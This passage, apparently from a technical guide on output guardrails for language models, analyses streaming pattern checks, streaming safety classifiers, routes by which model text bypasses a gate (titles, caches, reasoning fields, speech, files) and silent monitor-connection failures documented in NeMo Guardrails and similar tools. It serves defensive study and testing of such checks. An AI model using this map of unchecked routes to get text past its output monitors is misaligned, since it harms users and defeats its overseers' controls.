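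3. If both patterns of a family now match, withhold the chunk and block the stream for good. If several families match, report the one highest on the list.
4. If no family matches, release the chunk.

The third step comes before the fourth, so the chunk that completes a violation never leaves.

Checking text while it is still being written is difficult because a match can vanish as more text arrives. Frost illustrates this with a family of two whole words, "color" and "shape", and a stream of four chunks, two of which end in a space.

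| New chunk | Text so far | Does "color" match? | Does "shape" match? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s " | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color " | colors color | Yes, permanently | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes, permanently | Yes, for now | Withhold |

After the first chunk, the text ends in "color", which counts as a whole word because nothing follows it. The second chunk turns it into "colors", so it no longer matches. When the word appears again, a space follows it, so no later text can undo that match. The fourth chunk then completes the pair.

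A check that treated every match as permanent would go wrong after the first row. If the next chunk had been "s shape", the text would have read "colors shape", which doesn't contain the word "color", but the check would still have blocked it.

Frost's program turns each pattern into a finite automaton, a small map of the stages a match can go through. As it reads each character, the program updates a record of the stages that possible matches have reached. Otherwise, it keeps only the last character and a mark for any match that has become permanent. At the end of each chunk, it copies the record, works out what would match if the text stopped there, and bases its decision on the result. It then discards the copy, so a temporary match doesn't affect the original record.

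NeMo scans each new chunk together with the end of the previous one, with an overlap of 50 tokens by default. Frost shows that no fixed overlap is long enough for every pattern. For example, a pattern might require "warfarin" and "mg" on the same line with anything in between, and the model can always write a line longer than the overlap. With NeMo's defaults, suppose "warfarin" is token 140 and the dose comes at token 210. The first chunk ends before the dose, and the check of the second chunk starts at token 151, after the drug, so neither check finds the match. Frost's automaton only has to record that "warfarin" has appeared and that the line hasn't ended.

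He proves that the one-pass check and the full rescan reach the same decision after every chunk, up to and including the first one they block. This holds for every rule his pattern language can express, every text and every way of cutting the text into chunks. The proof goes character by character. The program starts a new attempt at every character, so any match that can use the next character either began earlier and is already in the record, or begins with that character. The record therefore never loses a possible match. Both checks find the same matching patterns at the end of each chunk and go down the same list in the same order, so they withhold the same chunk.

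The theorem compares two checks that receive the same chunks, so it doesn't show that the decision stays the same when the text is cut differently. For example, "color shapes" passes if it arrives in one piece, but if it arrives as "color shape" and "s", both checks block the first piece. Frost's claim that his design makes the supplier's way of cutting text irrelevant to the decision is therefore too strong for patterns that end at the edge of a word. An unlucky cut can block some harmless replies, but a reply that contains both words when complete is blocked however it is cut. A gate can avoid the problem by cutting chunks only after a space or a punctuation mark.

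Frost tested the Python and TypeScript programs that screen customers' output at his company, HEOSSI. For each of two sets of rules, he generated 10,000 texts and cut each at random in ten ways, then added known violations cut at every possible character. That made 101,653 cases with the company's private rules and 100,345 with a public substitute. The two programs and the full rescan agreed in every case.

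He also timed the one-pass check against rescanning with Python's built-in pattern search, on a harmless 16,384-character text. The figures are median times for the whole text.

| Characters per chunk | One-pass check | Rescanning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

With large chunks, rescanning is faster because there are few rescans and the built-in search is so fast. A user wouldn't notice the difference in any row. At four characters to a token, the pharmacy's model would need about 80 seconds to write such a reply, so even 769 milliseconds of checking would fit unnoticed into the pauses. The saving matters to an operator who runs thousands of streams on one machine. A team with a short list of patterns could reasonably choose rescanning, which is easier to review. Frost's software can also run both methods side by side and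 block the stream if their results differ.

Frost is HEOSSI's founder and chief technology officer, and nobody outside the company had repeated the tests when he published. There are only four families of production rules. They miss paraphrases and text that uses letters from other alphabets that look like English ones. In the pharmacy, a pattern for "5 mg" would miss "five milligrams". Frost makes no claim about how much harmful text the rules catch. His evidence for CONNECTION and WITHHOLDING is good, but it has no bearing on ADEQUACY.

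### Rules that a gate can enforce chunk by chunk

Frost's kind of rule suits streaming because a reply that has broken it normally stays broken. Once "warfarin" and "5 mg" are in the text, nothing the model adds will take them out. Other rules are different. A gate that can only withhold the next chunk can enforce a rule exactly if every forbidden reply has a beginning that no continuation could rescue. If A is the set of acceptable complete replies, the condition is:

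*For every reply y outside A, there is a beginning p of y such that no reply starting with p is in A.*

An easier way to apply the same condition is to check whether every acceptable reply would still be acceptable if it were cut off at any point. If so, the gate can enforce the rule by stopping the stream, because the text the user has already received is acceptable. If some acceptable reply has an unacceptable beginning, the gate must either release that beginning without knowing how the reply will end or block a reply that would have been acceptable. Frost places his work in an older line of research on security automata, which monitor a program and stop it before it takes a forbidden step.

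A reply can be harmful only as a whole. For example, someone might ask the pharmacy's assistant how to make an illegal drug from cold remedies, and the model might answer in ten steps, each harmless alone. The reply breaks the rule when the last necessary step completes the instructions, and later text can't undo that. An acceptable reply is still acceptable if it is cut short, since it only has fewer steps. The gate can therefore enforce this rule, provided that the check reads all the earlier steps each time. Enforcing it may not do any good, because the customer keeps nine steps and may find the tenth elsewhere. If nine steps are already dangerous, the rule should have forbidden an earlier step, such as the third.

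Later text can make earlier text acceptable, so a check cannot always judge a reply accurately from its first part. A reply might quote a fraudulent text message in full and then explain how to recognise it as a fraud. The complete reply is useful, but if it is cut off before the explanation, what remains is a fraudulent message ready to send. A check that allows the complete reply but blocks the message alone must wait for the explanation to apply that rule accurately.

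A rule that replies must end with a warning fails the test more plainly. Suppose the pharmacy requires every answer about a medicine to end with the advice to speak to a pharmacist. Any acceptable answer becomes unacceptable if its last sentence is missing. The gate also has no particular chunk to withhold, because the model could still add the warning after any sentence. If the model stops without adding it, the customer has already read the rest of the answer. If the gate stops the stream early for some other reason, it cuts off the warning and breaks the rule itself. The check therefore needs the complete text, and the gate has to hold the reply until the check returns a verdict.

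The pharmacy could avoid the wait by changing the rule so that the warning comes first. The application would send it as a fixed sentence before any model text, so the warning would still be there if the reply broke off later. The application could also add the warning at the end, since Frost mentions edit automata, which can insert text as well as stop it. But the customer would miss a warning at the end if the connection dropped or they had already closed the window.

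The cutting test also shows that stopping any stream can leave the user with a dangerous fragment. For example, "You can stop taking the tablets only if your doctor agrees" could be cut to "You can stop taking the tablets". A gate that releases text in whole sentences avoids the worst of these fragments. When it stops a stream, it should also add a fixed message after the last released sentence, saying that the answer is incomplete and that the customer should not act on it.

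### Classifiers that judge unfinished text

Most rules about harm call for judgement, and operators use trained classifiers to apply them. When a reply is streamed, the classifier has to judge text whose meaning may still change. "To stop taking warfarin, you would first need" could continue with advice to talk to a doctor or with a schedule for stopping without one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a start-up's report on its own streaming check, describes two errors that streaming adds to the usual ones. The check can stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, or it can detect a violation only after the user has seen it. Waiting for more text makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

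Qwen3Guard-Stream, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its developers had many replies labelled only as a whole and needed to find where the harm in each one began. They cut each harmful reply after every token and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85 per cent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that point to be unsafe itself.

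The largest streaming version had an average F1 score of 81.1 on English replies, against 83.9 for the version that reads complete replies. F1 combines the share of harmful replies that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. In a separate test, people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 replies, and the check's first alarm fell in that sentence nearly 86 per cent of the time. This is good timing, but a gate that releases each token after judging it may already have shown the user half the sentence.

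Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, which avoids false alarms from a single odd token. A gate that uses this rule should hold back one extra token, or the first unsafe token will reach the user before the second confirms it. The rule also can't flag a one-token reply, even though "Yes" can be a dangerous answer to a question about mixing medicines. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore also stops on a single token if the estimated probability of harm is at least 97.5 per cent. It is fast enough to check replies as they are written, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token for each reply on one high-end graphics chip handling 64 replies at once.

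In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold each sentence in a hidden buffer until a check passes the text so far, while the model writes the next sentence. They trained the check on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples cut near the point where a reply turns harmful. On average across five collections of test replies, the check caught 90.5 per cent of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 per cent of harmless ones at some point.

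Simulations estimated the delay by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens, cut into 16 pieces, with a check that takes 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Letting it keep writing during the checks adds only the last check, 36 milliseconds, as long as each piece takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a piece faster than the check can read it, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These results are simulated, but the arithmetic is simple and should apply to other services with a check of similar speed.

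Frequent checking causes some of the false alarms. If each check wrongly stops a harmless text 0.5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, 12 checks will stop 5.8 per cent of harmless replies. The rate would probably be lower than 7.41 per cent on ordinary traffic, because some of the test collections consist of replies chosen for being hard to tell from harmful ones.

The 90.5 per cent figure needs careful reading because Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply, whereas a gate should be judged by how many harmful sentences it lets through. If most harmful replies in a test are harmful from their first word, a check can score well by judging the question and ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this fault in the first version of their own check. Only 2.2 per cent of the 144,721 harmful replies in its training data began with anything harmless.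 When they tested it on pairs of replies to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it judged both correctly in only 13.9 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

They corrected this by training on another 106,043 replies, in which half the harmful ones turned harmful partway through, and averaging the new model with the old. The F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38 per cent. SentGuard's training data includes safe and unsafe replies to similar questions, which should discourage the same shortcut. A buyer of any streaming check should still ask for its results on matched pairs, because a check that reads only the question does not check the output.

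In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the missing context by predicting it. Their system starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. When that model flags a token, a second process predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the text as a whole and gives its own judgement. The system blocks the reply only if both judgements are "unsafe". The results below are for replies by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks are disguised harmful requests, and the harmless material deals with sensitive subjects.

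| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, smallest version | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, largest version | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream without the second judgement | 12.0% | 28.7% |

The second judgement accounts for almost all the fall in wrongful refusals. It also let slightly more attacks through, as expected when a text must fail twice to be stopped. The improvement against attacks came from retraining the first model, but one attack in eight still succeeded, which is far too many for a hard-safety rule.

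The second process runs alongside the first and may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, which takes about two seconds even at 500 tokens a second. During that time the text's only judgement is a fail, so a fail-closed gate has to hold the flagged token and everything after it, and the customer sees the reply pause mid-sentence. If the gate keeps releasing text during the wait to keep the stream smooth, the pharmacy's customer could read another hundred tokens of a reply that the check is about to reject.

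## The routes by which model text reaches a reader

Applications send model text to many places besides the main reply. The ROUTES condition requires a gate on every delivery route, and IDENTITY requires that the reader receive the same text that was checked. To test either condition, an operator first needs to know what counts as a route.

### What counts as a delivery route

A delivery route is a sequence of components, from a model to a person, in which each component can pass model text to the next. A route counts even if nobody has used it yet, because unreviewed text must never reach a user. Copies and excerpts of model text are also model text, as is any translation or summary that a model writes. The fallback reply is not model text, because staff wrote it.

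The reader is always a person, not a program, so if the model writes an email inside a tool call, the route continues through the mail service to whoever opens the message.

Staff who read the logs are readers, but someone has to read withheld replies to find out whether the check was right. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a gate that stops an AI tutor from giving away solutions. The system logs the model's raw output for every interaction, along with any fallback that replaced it. Its guarantee covers the text it releases, not the log. Other operators can make the same exception if they state it in their promise and name the people it covers. The exception should be narrow, because an engineer studying a failed reply knows that it failed, but a pharmacist who finds the same text in a customer's file may act on it.

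A conversation title is model text if a model wrote it or if the application made it from the first 40 characters of the reply, but not if the application copied it from the customer's question.

A summary of a model's reply is new text, so it stays unreleased until the gate passes it, whether the reply itself passed or was withheld. For a withheld reply about warfarin, the pharmacy's check could reasonably pass the summary "The customer asked about warfarin and received no answer", but it should fail "The assistant recommended 5 mg".

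### An inventory of routes

Developers tend to check the main reply first. *guardscope* (2026), a paper on measuring which actions such checks cover, describes toolkits that define a sequence of checks around the model call. If the application makes another model call elsewhere, that call needs its own checks.

The table assumes an application that checks only the finished main reply. "Documented" means a vendor's documentation or a public bug report describes a route of this kind. "Reasoning" means the entry follows from how such applications usually work.

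| Group | Route | How it escapes the check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply itself | Streamed | The user reads the chunks before the check sees the finished reply | Documented |
| | Regenerated | The "try again" button calls the model through separate code | Reasoning |
| | Resumed | After a lost connection, the application replays text it saved before the check | Reasoning |
| | Requested by a program | The check runs only for the web page | Documented |
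| Text around it | Titles, tags, suggested questions | Separate model calls write them | Documented |
| | Visible reasoning | It arrives in a field the check doesn't read | Documented |
| | Tool-call contents | The application passes them on before there is a reply to check | Documented |
| Stored text | Cache | The application saves an answer before the check and serves it to the next customer | Reasoning |
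| | History | Another program writes messages into the record that the screen displays | Documented |
| | Memory | A model condenses old messages, and the result turns up in a later conversation | Reasoning |
| | Shared links, exports | The application builds them from the stored record, which may hold withheld text | Reasoning |
| Other channels | Email, notifications | A tool call hands the text to a mail or messaging service | Reasoning |
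| | Speech | The check reads text, and the output is sound | Documented |
| | Files | The user downloads them by another path | Documented |
| Exceptional paths | Error messages | The error quotes the output that caused it | Reasoning |
| | Backup models | The check belongs to the usual model only | Documented |
| | Debug views | They show raw output so that developers can see it | Reasoning |
| | A second application | It calls the same model directly | Documented |

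NeuralTrust, a company that sells checks for model traffic, warns that when a client asks for a stream, LiteLLM sends the chunks before it runs the check that follows the model call on the assembled reply. NeuralTrust's own integration therefore includes a separate streaming hook (a point where developers can insert code), which can buffer the reply and apply the policy before sending any of it. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* lists different hooks for complete replies and for streams, so a developer can easily cover one and forget the other.

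The best-documented examples of model text outside the reply come from Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can run on their own servers. According to Open WebUI's *Task Models*, the software makes background calls, separate from the one that answers the user, to write titles, tags, suggested questions, autocomplete text, search queries and summaries of older messages. Administrators can assign this work to a smaller, cheaper model, and if that model is no longer available, the chat's own model takes over. If an operator has attached a check to only one of the two models, this switch could change whether titles are checked. Administrators can turn off titles, tags, suggested questions and autocomplete separately, which is simpler than checking them.

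A bug report for a Drupal module shows how text can reach users through a generated title. The module's answers contained an internal marker, SOURCES_USED, that users were not supposed to see. paulsheldrake traced how the marker could end up in titles, which the module cleaned only by stripping HTML tags. The fix removes the marker from the answer before sending it to the title-writing model, and again from the title the model returns. The marker was harmless, but more sensitive text, such as a dose, could have reached users the same way.

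Even a product built to check output can leave some of it unchecked. API7's gateway AISIX scans a model's answer but usually not the reasoning the model generates. Earlier versions happened to scan reasoning on three paths, where they blocked a reply even if only its reasoning contained a forbidden word. API7 notes that the current version lets such a reply through. For generated speech and images, AISIX checks only the request. In live sessions, it scans text but relays binary data, which can include audio, without checking it.

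AISIX also runs no checks on files that users upload or download through it. Its usage records don't show the omission, so an operator who has attached a fail-closed check to the whole environment gets no sign that the check doesn't cover files. A check attached to one model doesn't run when a request names a group that includes the model, so an operator who creates a group to provide a backup has to attach the check to the group.

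Programs, as well as people, can request replies. In March 2026, Open WebUI's *API Endpoints* listed an output filter that ran automatically for the web interface, but a program calling the service directly had to make a second call to request it. By August, Open WebUI described output hooks for every request, so that gap seems to have closed. The software still offered a passthrough to the native interface of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. An operator should assume the filter does not cover the passthrough until a test shows that it does.

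A single address can lead to several routes. Open WebUI's *Server-Side Tool Calling* describes one that behaves in three ways, depending on the fields in the request. The answer may appear in the chat record while the web response is empty, the answer may come back in the response, or the caller may receive the model's raw tool calls. In the first case, a gate that read only web responses would miss an answer that was on the user's screen. Open WebUI's *backend controlled ui compatible flow* explains how a company's own server can add an assistant message to the chat record, where it looks exactly like a normal reply.

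### Testing coverage on a drawing

A list of routes helps people remember what to look for, but it can't show that no route is missing. Coverage is easier to test on a graph where each component is a point and an arrow runs from A to B if A can pass model text to B. M is the set of all models in the graph, R is the set of readers the promise protects, and C is the set of gates.

*Coverage is complete if, once every gate in C is deleted, no sequence of arrows leads from a member of M to a member of R.*

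A short program can run the test:

```
reached = every model
repeat until nothing new is added:
    for each arrow from A to B:
        if A is in reached and B is not a gate:
            add B to reached
coverage is complete if reached contains no reader
```

Suppose the pharmacy's system has ten components. The application saves each draft as soon as the model writes it, so a customer whose connection drops can read the answer later. A second, smaller model writes overnight summaries for the staff.

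| Component | Passes model text to |
|---|---|
| Model | Application |
| Application | Gate, conversation store |
| Gate | Chat window, conversation store, email service |
| Conversation store | Chat window, summary writer, application |
| Summary writer (a model) | Staff dashboard |
| Chat window | Customer |
| Email service | Customer |
| Staff dashboard | Pharmacist |
| Customer | Nobody (reader) |
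| Pharmacist | Nobody (reader) |

Model text can reach the customer without passing through the gate. It goes from the model to the application, then to the conversation store, and from there to the chat window. A customer who reloads the page can therefore read a draft that failed the check. Nobody would notice this in normal use, because the gate handles every reply that arrives without an interruption.

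To fix this, the pharmacy removes the arrow from the application to the store, so that only the gate can save a reply. Customers who lose their connection during a check now have to wait for the verdict. If the pharmacy repeats the test from the main model, the test stops at the application.

The test isn't finished, because it has to start from every model and the summary writer is also a model. Arrows lead from the summary writer to the dashboard and the pharmacist. Its summaries haven't been checked, even though the replies it reads have. A customer might write "I used to take 5 mg of warfarin", get an answer with no dose in it, and appear on the dashboard the next morning as "Takes warfarin 5 mg". The pharmacy therefore sends summaries to the gate, which passes them to the dashboard. On the third run, the search starts from both models and reaches only the application, so coverage is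 complete for this drawing.

The test for coverage gives a yes or a no, because keeping unreviewed text from users requires a gate on every route. A percentage would be less useful, because an application with gates on 19 of its 20 routes has 95 per cent coverage, but the remaining route might deliver most of the text.

### What the drawing can leave out

The test finds every uncovered route in the drawing, but it can't find routes that the drawing leaves out. If the debug view is missing from the drawing, the test will pass even if that view shows users unreviewed text. The result is also reliable only if everything labelled a gate in the drawing actually withholds text.

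Drawings of these routes go out of date quickly. Releasebot's *Open WebUI Release Notes* (2026) lists voice calls, comments, side chats and notifications among the additions in version 0.13.0, released on 3 November 2026. A drawing made in October includes none of them. Some may never show model text, but someone has to check each one before the upgrade.

Records that someone else keeps can reveal components missing from the diagram. Suppose the supplier bills the pharmacy for 1.3 million model calls in a month, excluding those made by the check itself, but the gate has checked only a million texts. The other 300,000 calls may be failed requests, or they may come from a feature that nobody included in the diagram. Sending known strings through the live system can also expose a missing route, but only if the test uses that route.

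### Designs that rely less on the drawing

An operator can also build the system so that a forgotten route fails to work, instead of working without a check.

**One exit.** All text for users leaves through a single gate, and network rules stop every other component from contacting users. If a developer forgets to connect a new feature to the gate, the feature shows nothing, and someone will report the problem. Zhang and colleagues built a single exit of this kind, called a release gate, inside the software that runs the model. The gate contains no detection logic, so adding a detector doesn't require changing it.

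Every reply then depends on one component, which has to keep up with the traffic, handle every format and keep many requests separate. Serving software generates many replies at once in a shared batch, and a reply's position in the batch can change while the model is writing it. Zhang and colleagues attach each verdict to its request's number and clear the record when a new request arrives. When they removed these safeguards, ordinary batching released 878 responses to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, that the same policy otherwise refused. With the safeguards on, they found no mix-ups in 23,856 tests of one set of policies.

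The design blocks unreviewed text only on the route it controls. Zhang and colleagues' gate covers text released to the requester in single-turn requests, and they leave tool outputs and conversation history to future work. In the pharmacy example, a gate on the website would not check text sent through a mail service with its own internet connection.

A commercial model answers only callers with a valid key, so if the gate's server has the only key, every other application has to go through that server to use the model. Without this restriction, using the gate is optional. NeuralTrust points out that traffic sent directly to a provider bypasses its LiteLLM integration, and that the integration doesn't monitor what an AI agent does on a developer's own machine. At the other end of the route, the gate can likewise hold the only password to the mail service and the only permission to write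 to the conversation store.

Forcing traffic through a gateway takes mostly administrative work. Someone has to replace old keys, remove copies from forgotten scripts and provide access for developers who need to experiment. A developer with a personal account can still call the same model outside the gateway, and a model running on the company's own computers may not require a key. The gateway also helps only with the text it checks. For example, the files and reasoning that AISIX does not scan still pass through it.

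**A data type for released text.** In many programming languages, the compiler, which prepares code to run, rejects code that gives a function the wrong type of value. The pharmacy's programmers can define a type called ReleasedText that only the gate can create, and write every display function to accept only that type.

```
type ReleasedText        # only the gate module can create one

function gate(text)  returns ReleasedText
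function show(message: ReleasedText)
function send_email(address, body: ReleasedText)
```

A programmer who later adds notifications and passes them a raw title gets an error before the program runs, even if she has never seen the drawing.

Adding a type for released text to an old program means changing every function that displays or sends text, and staff-written text needs an approved way to get that type. Joining or trimming released texts has to produce ordinary text that goes back through the gate, or unchecked wording would be marked as released. The protection is lost once the application writes the text to a database or sends it across a network, because the text becomes an ordinary string and the program that reads it can't determine where it came from. In Python or Ruby, a determined programmer can also create a value of the type without using the gate.

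**A signed fingerprint.** Text that travels between programs can take proof of its verdict with it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a text, and changing a single character changes it. After a pass, the gate computes the fingerprint and signs it with a secret key:

*signature = Sign(gate's key, fingerprint of the text + conversation number + rule version)*

The exit recomputes the fingerprint from the text it is about to send and verifies the signature. If the fingerprint and signature don't match, it sends the fallback reply. In the earlier example of reply 4471, a regenerated version went out on the old version's pass. With this design, the exit would stop the new version because its fingerprint is different.

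The other fields prevent a valid signature from being reused where it doesn't apply. The conversation number prevents a component from delivering one customer's reply to another, and the rule version makes old passes expire when the pharmacy tightens its rule. The pass needs a signature because any component can compute a plain fingerprint. If the gate signs with a private key and the exit has only the matching public key, a fault in the exit can't produce false passes.

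Computing the signatures takes far less time than the check does. The main drawback is that harmless changes to the text also invalidate them. A component that removes a space at the end of a reply will trigger the fallback reply every time, until somebody finds the cause. Streaming needs a signature for each chunk, covering its position and all the text before it. Signatures don't protect an exit that doesn't verify them, and they don't cover what the user's browser does with the text afterwards.

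### When text changes after its check

Most changes to checked text are deliberate. Applications format replies, fill in names and translate, and each step can make acceptable text unacceptable. If y is the checked text and f is a later change, the reader sees f(y), which has not been checked. If the operator checks f(y) instead, no one has to show that f never makes acceptable text unacceptable. That argument would have to hold for every possible reply, and someone would have to repeat it whenever f changed.

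A template is a common example. Suppose the model returns only the number "5", which the pharmacy's rule does not count as a dose, and the application inserts it into the sentence "Take __ mg once a day". The customer then reads a complete dosing instruction, although the check covered only the digit.

Deleting text after a check can also produce text that the check would have caught. Open WebUI's *Filter Function* shows developers how to remove a smiling emoji from each chunk of a reply. If the model writes "5", the emoji and then "mg", an earlier check for a number followed by "mg" won't match, but the customer will see "5mg" after the filter runs. Another example in the guide adds bold formatting to every finished reply, which would break a signed fingerprint without changing any words.

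Some systems replace personal details in the user's message with placeholders before sending it to the model, then restore the details in the reply. A check that runs before the details are restored examines text that still contains placeholders. firestaerter3 reported a fault in which the details were restored on some routes but not in streams in one supplier's format, where the code passed the raw data through with the placeholders still in it. Two customers could therefore receive different text from the same reply, depending on the route.

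Translation by a model produces entirely new text. The translator appears on the drawing as another model, so the graph test will find an unguarded route from it to the reader. The test won't find templates or emoji filters, because they aren't models, so IDENTITY requires a separate search for them. A check placed after the translator must work in every language the service offers.

Joining fragments can also create meaning that none of them had. For example, one model writes "For warfarin, follow the dose below", another writes a table of numbers for a different drug, and the application puts them on one page. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a design for systems in which several models share a task, uses the same gate at six points, including on retrieved memories, tool results and the joined answers. In its outline of the procedure, the system passes the last gate and then synthesises the answer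 it returns, so if a model does the synthesis, no gate checks the final wording. The tests don't show whether this matters. Most of the protection came from the gate on the user's question, and removing any of the others had little effect, so the attacks did little to test the later gates.

A gateway can prevent some mismatches by building its output from what it has read. On its main chat route, AISIX decodes each piece of the model's stream and builds a new one for the caller, so a piece it can't decode never goes out. On two other routes it forwards the supplier's data, and a well-formed piece of an unfamiliar type reaches the caller unchecked. API7 does this deliberately, because rejecting unfamiliar pieces would cut off correct replies that now arrive intact. An operator with a hard-safety rule would probably accept the broken replies to keep unchecked text from users.

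The last change usually happens on the user's device, where the browser turns formatting codes into a page. Code that puts the "m" of "mg" in bold separates the two letters in the text the check reads, but the customer still sees "5 mg". A reply can also include the address of an image, which the browser fetches only when the page opens, so the check never sees what the picture contains. Because the pharmacy can't run its check in the customer's browser after the page appears, it can send plain text, or it can allow only a few kinds of formatting, block outside images, and have the check read both the code and the words it will display.

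## Checks that run but do not decide

A gate on every route does no good if the check behind it does not affect what the gate does. The CONNECTION condition requires the check to receive the whole text and its verdict to reach the gate. If either part fails, a check can run on every reply and never make a mistake, yet users can receive the same text they would have received without it.

### A match that blocked nothing

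Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a fault of this kind in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library of checks. The check was a pattern matcher. According to NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, it can "detect and block" matching text in a model's replies, so a developer who listed a forbidden pattern had good reason to expect the library to stop any reply containing it. In the faulty version, this happened instead:

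1. A reply contained a string that matched a forbidden pattern.
2. The library gave the reply to the pattern matcher.
3. The pattern matcher found the string and returned a result with `is_match=true`.
4. No instruction in the library turned that result into a decision to block.
5. The library let the reply through.

The repaired version added the missing "output mapping" instruction and blocked the same string. A better pattern would not have helped, because the original pattern had already matched.

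Liao doesn't explain why the library released a reply when it had no instruction either way. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* suggests a likely reason: it documents a fallback for checks without a mapping. If the check returns true or false, the fallback treats true as "allowed". If the check returns a number, the fallback blocks anything below 0.5. For any other type of result, it allows the text. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, the pattern matcher returns a record with three fields: whether anything matched, the text, and the patterns that matched. Because a record is neither a true-or-false value nor a number, the fallback would allow the text. It would also have allowed the text if the matcher had returned only "true" for "match found".

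A gate that meets the WITHHOLDING condition would have stopped this reply, because the matcher's record wasn't a pass. It would also have stopped every harmless reply, since the matcher returns a record for those too, so the developers would have found the missing mapping the first time they tried the software.

NVIDIA has since removed the fallback. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* explain that from version 0.24.0, a check can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text, and code that still supplies an output mapping causes an error. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* adds that the library no longer infers a decision from a number or a record. A decision can still have no effect in two cases. If a developer writes a custom script around a check and leaves out the lines that read the decision and stop the reply, the check runs without effect. The library also applies "transform" decisions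 only to finished replies, so a check that masks a dose will not do so in a streamed reply.

### Four families of broken connection

Liao collected 18 cases in which a check missed something, or its result had no effect, while the surrounding software kept working. Liao sorts them into four families by which step failed first.

In carrier failures, the information a check needs has moved to a part of the message that the check doesn't read. Liao's example is Invariant, a program that compares the actions of AI agents with written policies. It reported only violations in events still marked as pending. When a message contained a tool call, the software put the "pending" mark on the outer message but not on the tool call inside, so Invariant detected the forbidden call and then discarded the finding. The same failure would occur in the pharmacy if a new version of the model's interface put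 part of each answer in a second field while the check still read only the first.

The NeMo case is an adapter failure, in which the check returns the right result but the software fails to translate it into an action. An adapter is code that converts one component's output into a form another component can use.

Some messages describe the same event twice, and a check may rely on the wrong description. Liao classes this as an authority failure. For example, an agent's message might have harmless wording in its text field and, in a separate structured field, the tool call that the software will carry out. A check that reads only the text field passes the message. The same risk arises with output checks if an application stores plain and formatted versions of each reply, checks the plain one and displays the formatted one.

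Surface failures occur when software accepts a new kind of request or stream that the check never inspects. For example, a check on users' requests might read the `messages` field, while the software also accepts a newer request format that puts the text in `input`. For those newer requests, the check receives empty or outdated text and finds nothing wrong. Liao lists images and live stream chunks as other surfaces that a check built for text messages can miss.

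A gate that requires a completed pass protects well against adapter failures, because an untranslated result doesn't count as a pass. It doesn't protect against a check that reads an empty field, because the check still returns a valid pass for the empty input. The gate can catch the most obvious of these faults by comparing lengths. If the check reports that it read 0 characters and the gate is holding 900, the gate should withhold the text.

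### The canary contract

Liao needed a way to show that each suspected fault was real, because a code change that looks like a repair may only add a feature or tidy something up. The method, a canary contract, is a small test with five parts: two versions of the software, a boundary the older version was supposed to enforce, a canary, a test of whether the check detected the canary, and a test of whether the software acted on it.

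Suppose the pharmacy's application starts to show a headline above each reply, and its developers later discover that the headline doesn't go to the check. They write a repair and test it with a canary contract that compares the versions before and after the repair. The contract's boundary is the pharmacy's existing rule, which covers everything on the page. The developers add the canary, the string "ZEBRA-7316", to the forbidden patterns and put it only in the headline. Then they run both versions and record what the check received and what appeared on the screen.

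Where the developers put the test string matters more than which string they choose. If they put "ZEBRA-7316" in both the headline and the reply, the check would find it in the reply, the gate would withhold everything, and the faulty version would pass the test. Liao makes the same point about testing with a generic harmful prompt, which may produce the same content in every field.

Separate tests of seeing and acting help to locate the fault:

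| Did the check see the canary? | Did the gate withhold it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The text never reached the check |
| Yes | No | The verdict never reached the gate, or the gate ignored it |
| Yes | Yes | The connection works for this field in this version |
| No | Yes | Something else stopped the text, such as a crash or another check |

Liao counted a case only if the older version missed the canary, the newer one caught it, and there was evidence that the developers had meant the older version to enforce the boundary. The main evidence was an existing test in eight cases, the developers' discussion in five, the configuration or documentation in four, and the software's behaviour on an equivalent kind of message in one.

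Liao excluded versions that crashed or failed closed when the information went missing. The collection therefore contains only silent failures and can't show how many other failures a fail-closed gate would have made visible.

### Why ordinary tests pass

With a working connection, the application delivers a reply if it passes the check and the fallback reply if it fails. With a broken connection of the NeMo kind, the application delivers the original reply in both cases. The two applications behave identically whenever a reply passes, so no number of tests with acceptable replies can distinguish them. A test has to include a reply that the check should fail and examine what the application delivers.

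Most tests of a chatbot examine whether it answers questions properly, so they rarely include such a reply. If one reply in a thousand breaks the pharmacy's rule, a team that tries 500 ordinary questions has a 61 per cent chance of getting no violations. Even if one does occur, the tester has to recognise it, and she may assume the check allowed it for a reason.

Liao compared kinds of test on five of the 18 cases: Invariant, the NeMo pattern matcher, CrewAI, Haystack (another toolkit for building applications on language models) and a case about redacting LangChain streams. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five. Testing only whether the canary reached the check was not enough for NeMo and Haystack, where the fault occurred later. The full contract, which put the canary on the changed surface and tested any resulting action, recorded both the fault and the repair.

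Liao chose these five to represent the collection, so the comparison is a demonstration and doesn't measure how often each kind of test fails. A larger sample would add little support for the main result, which follows from the argument about acceptable replies.

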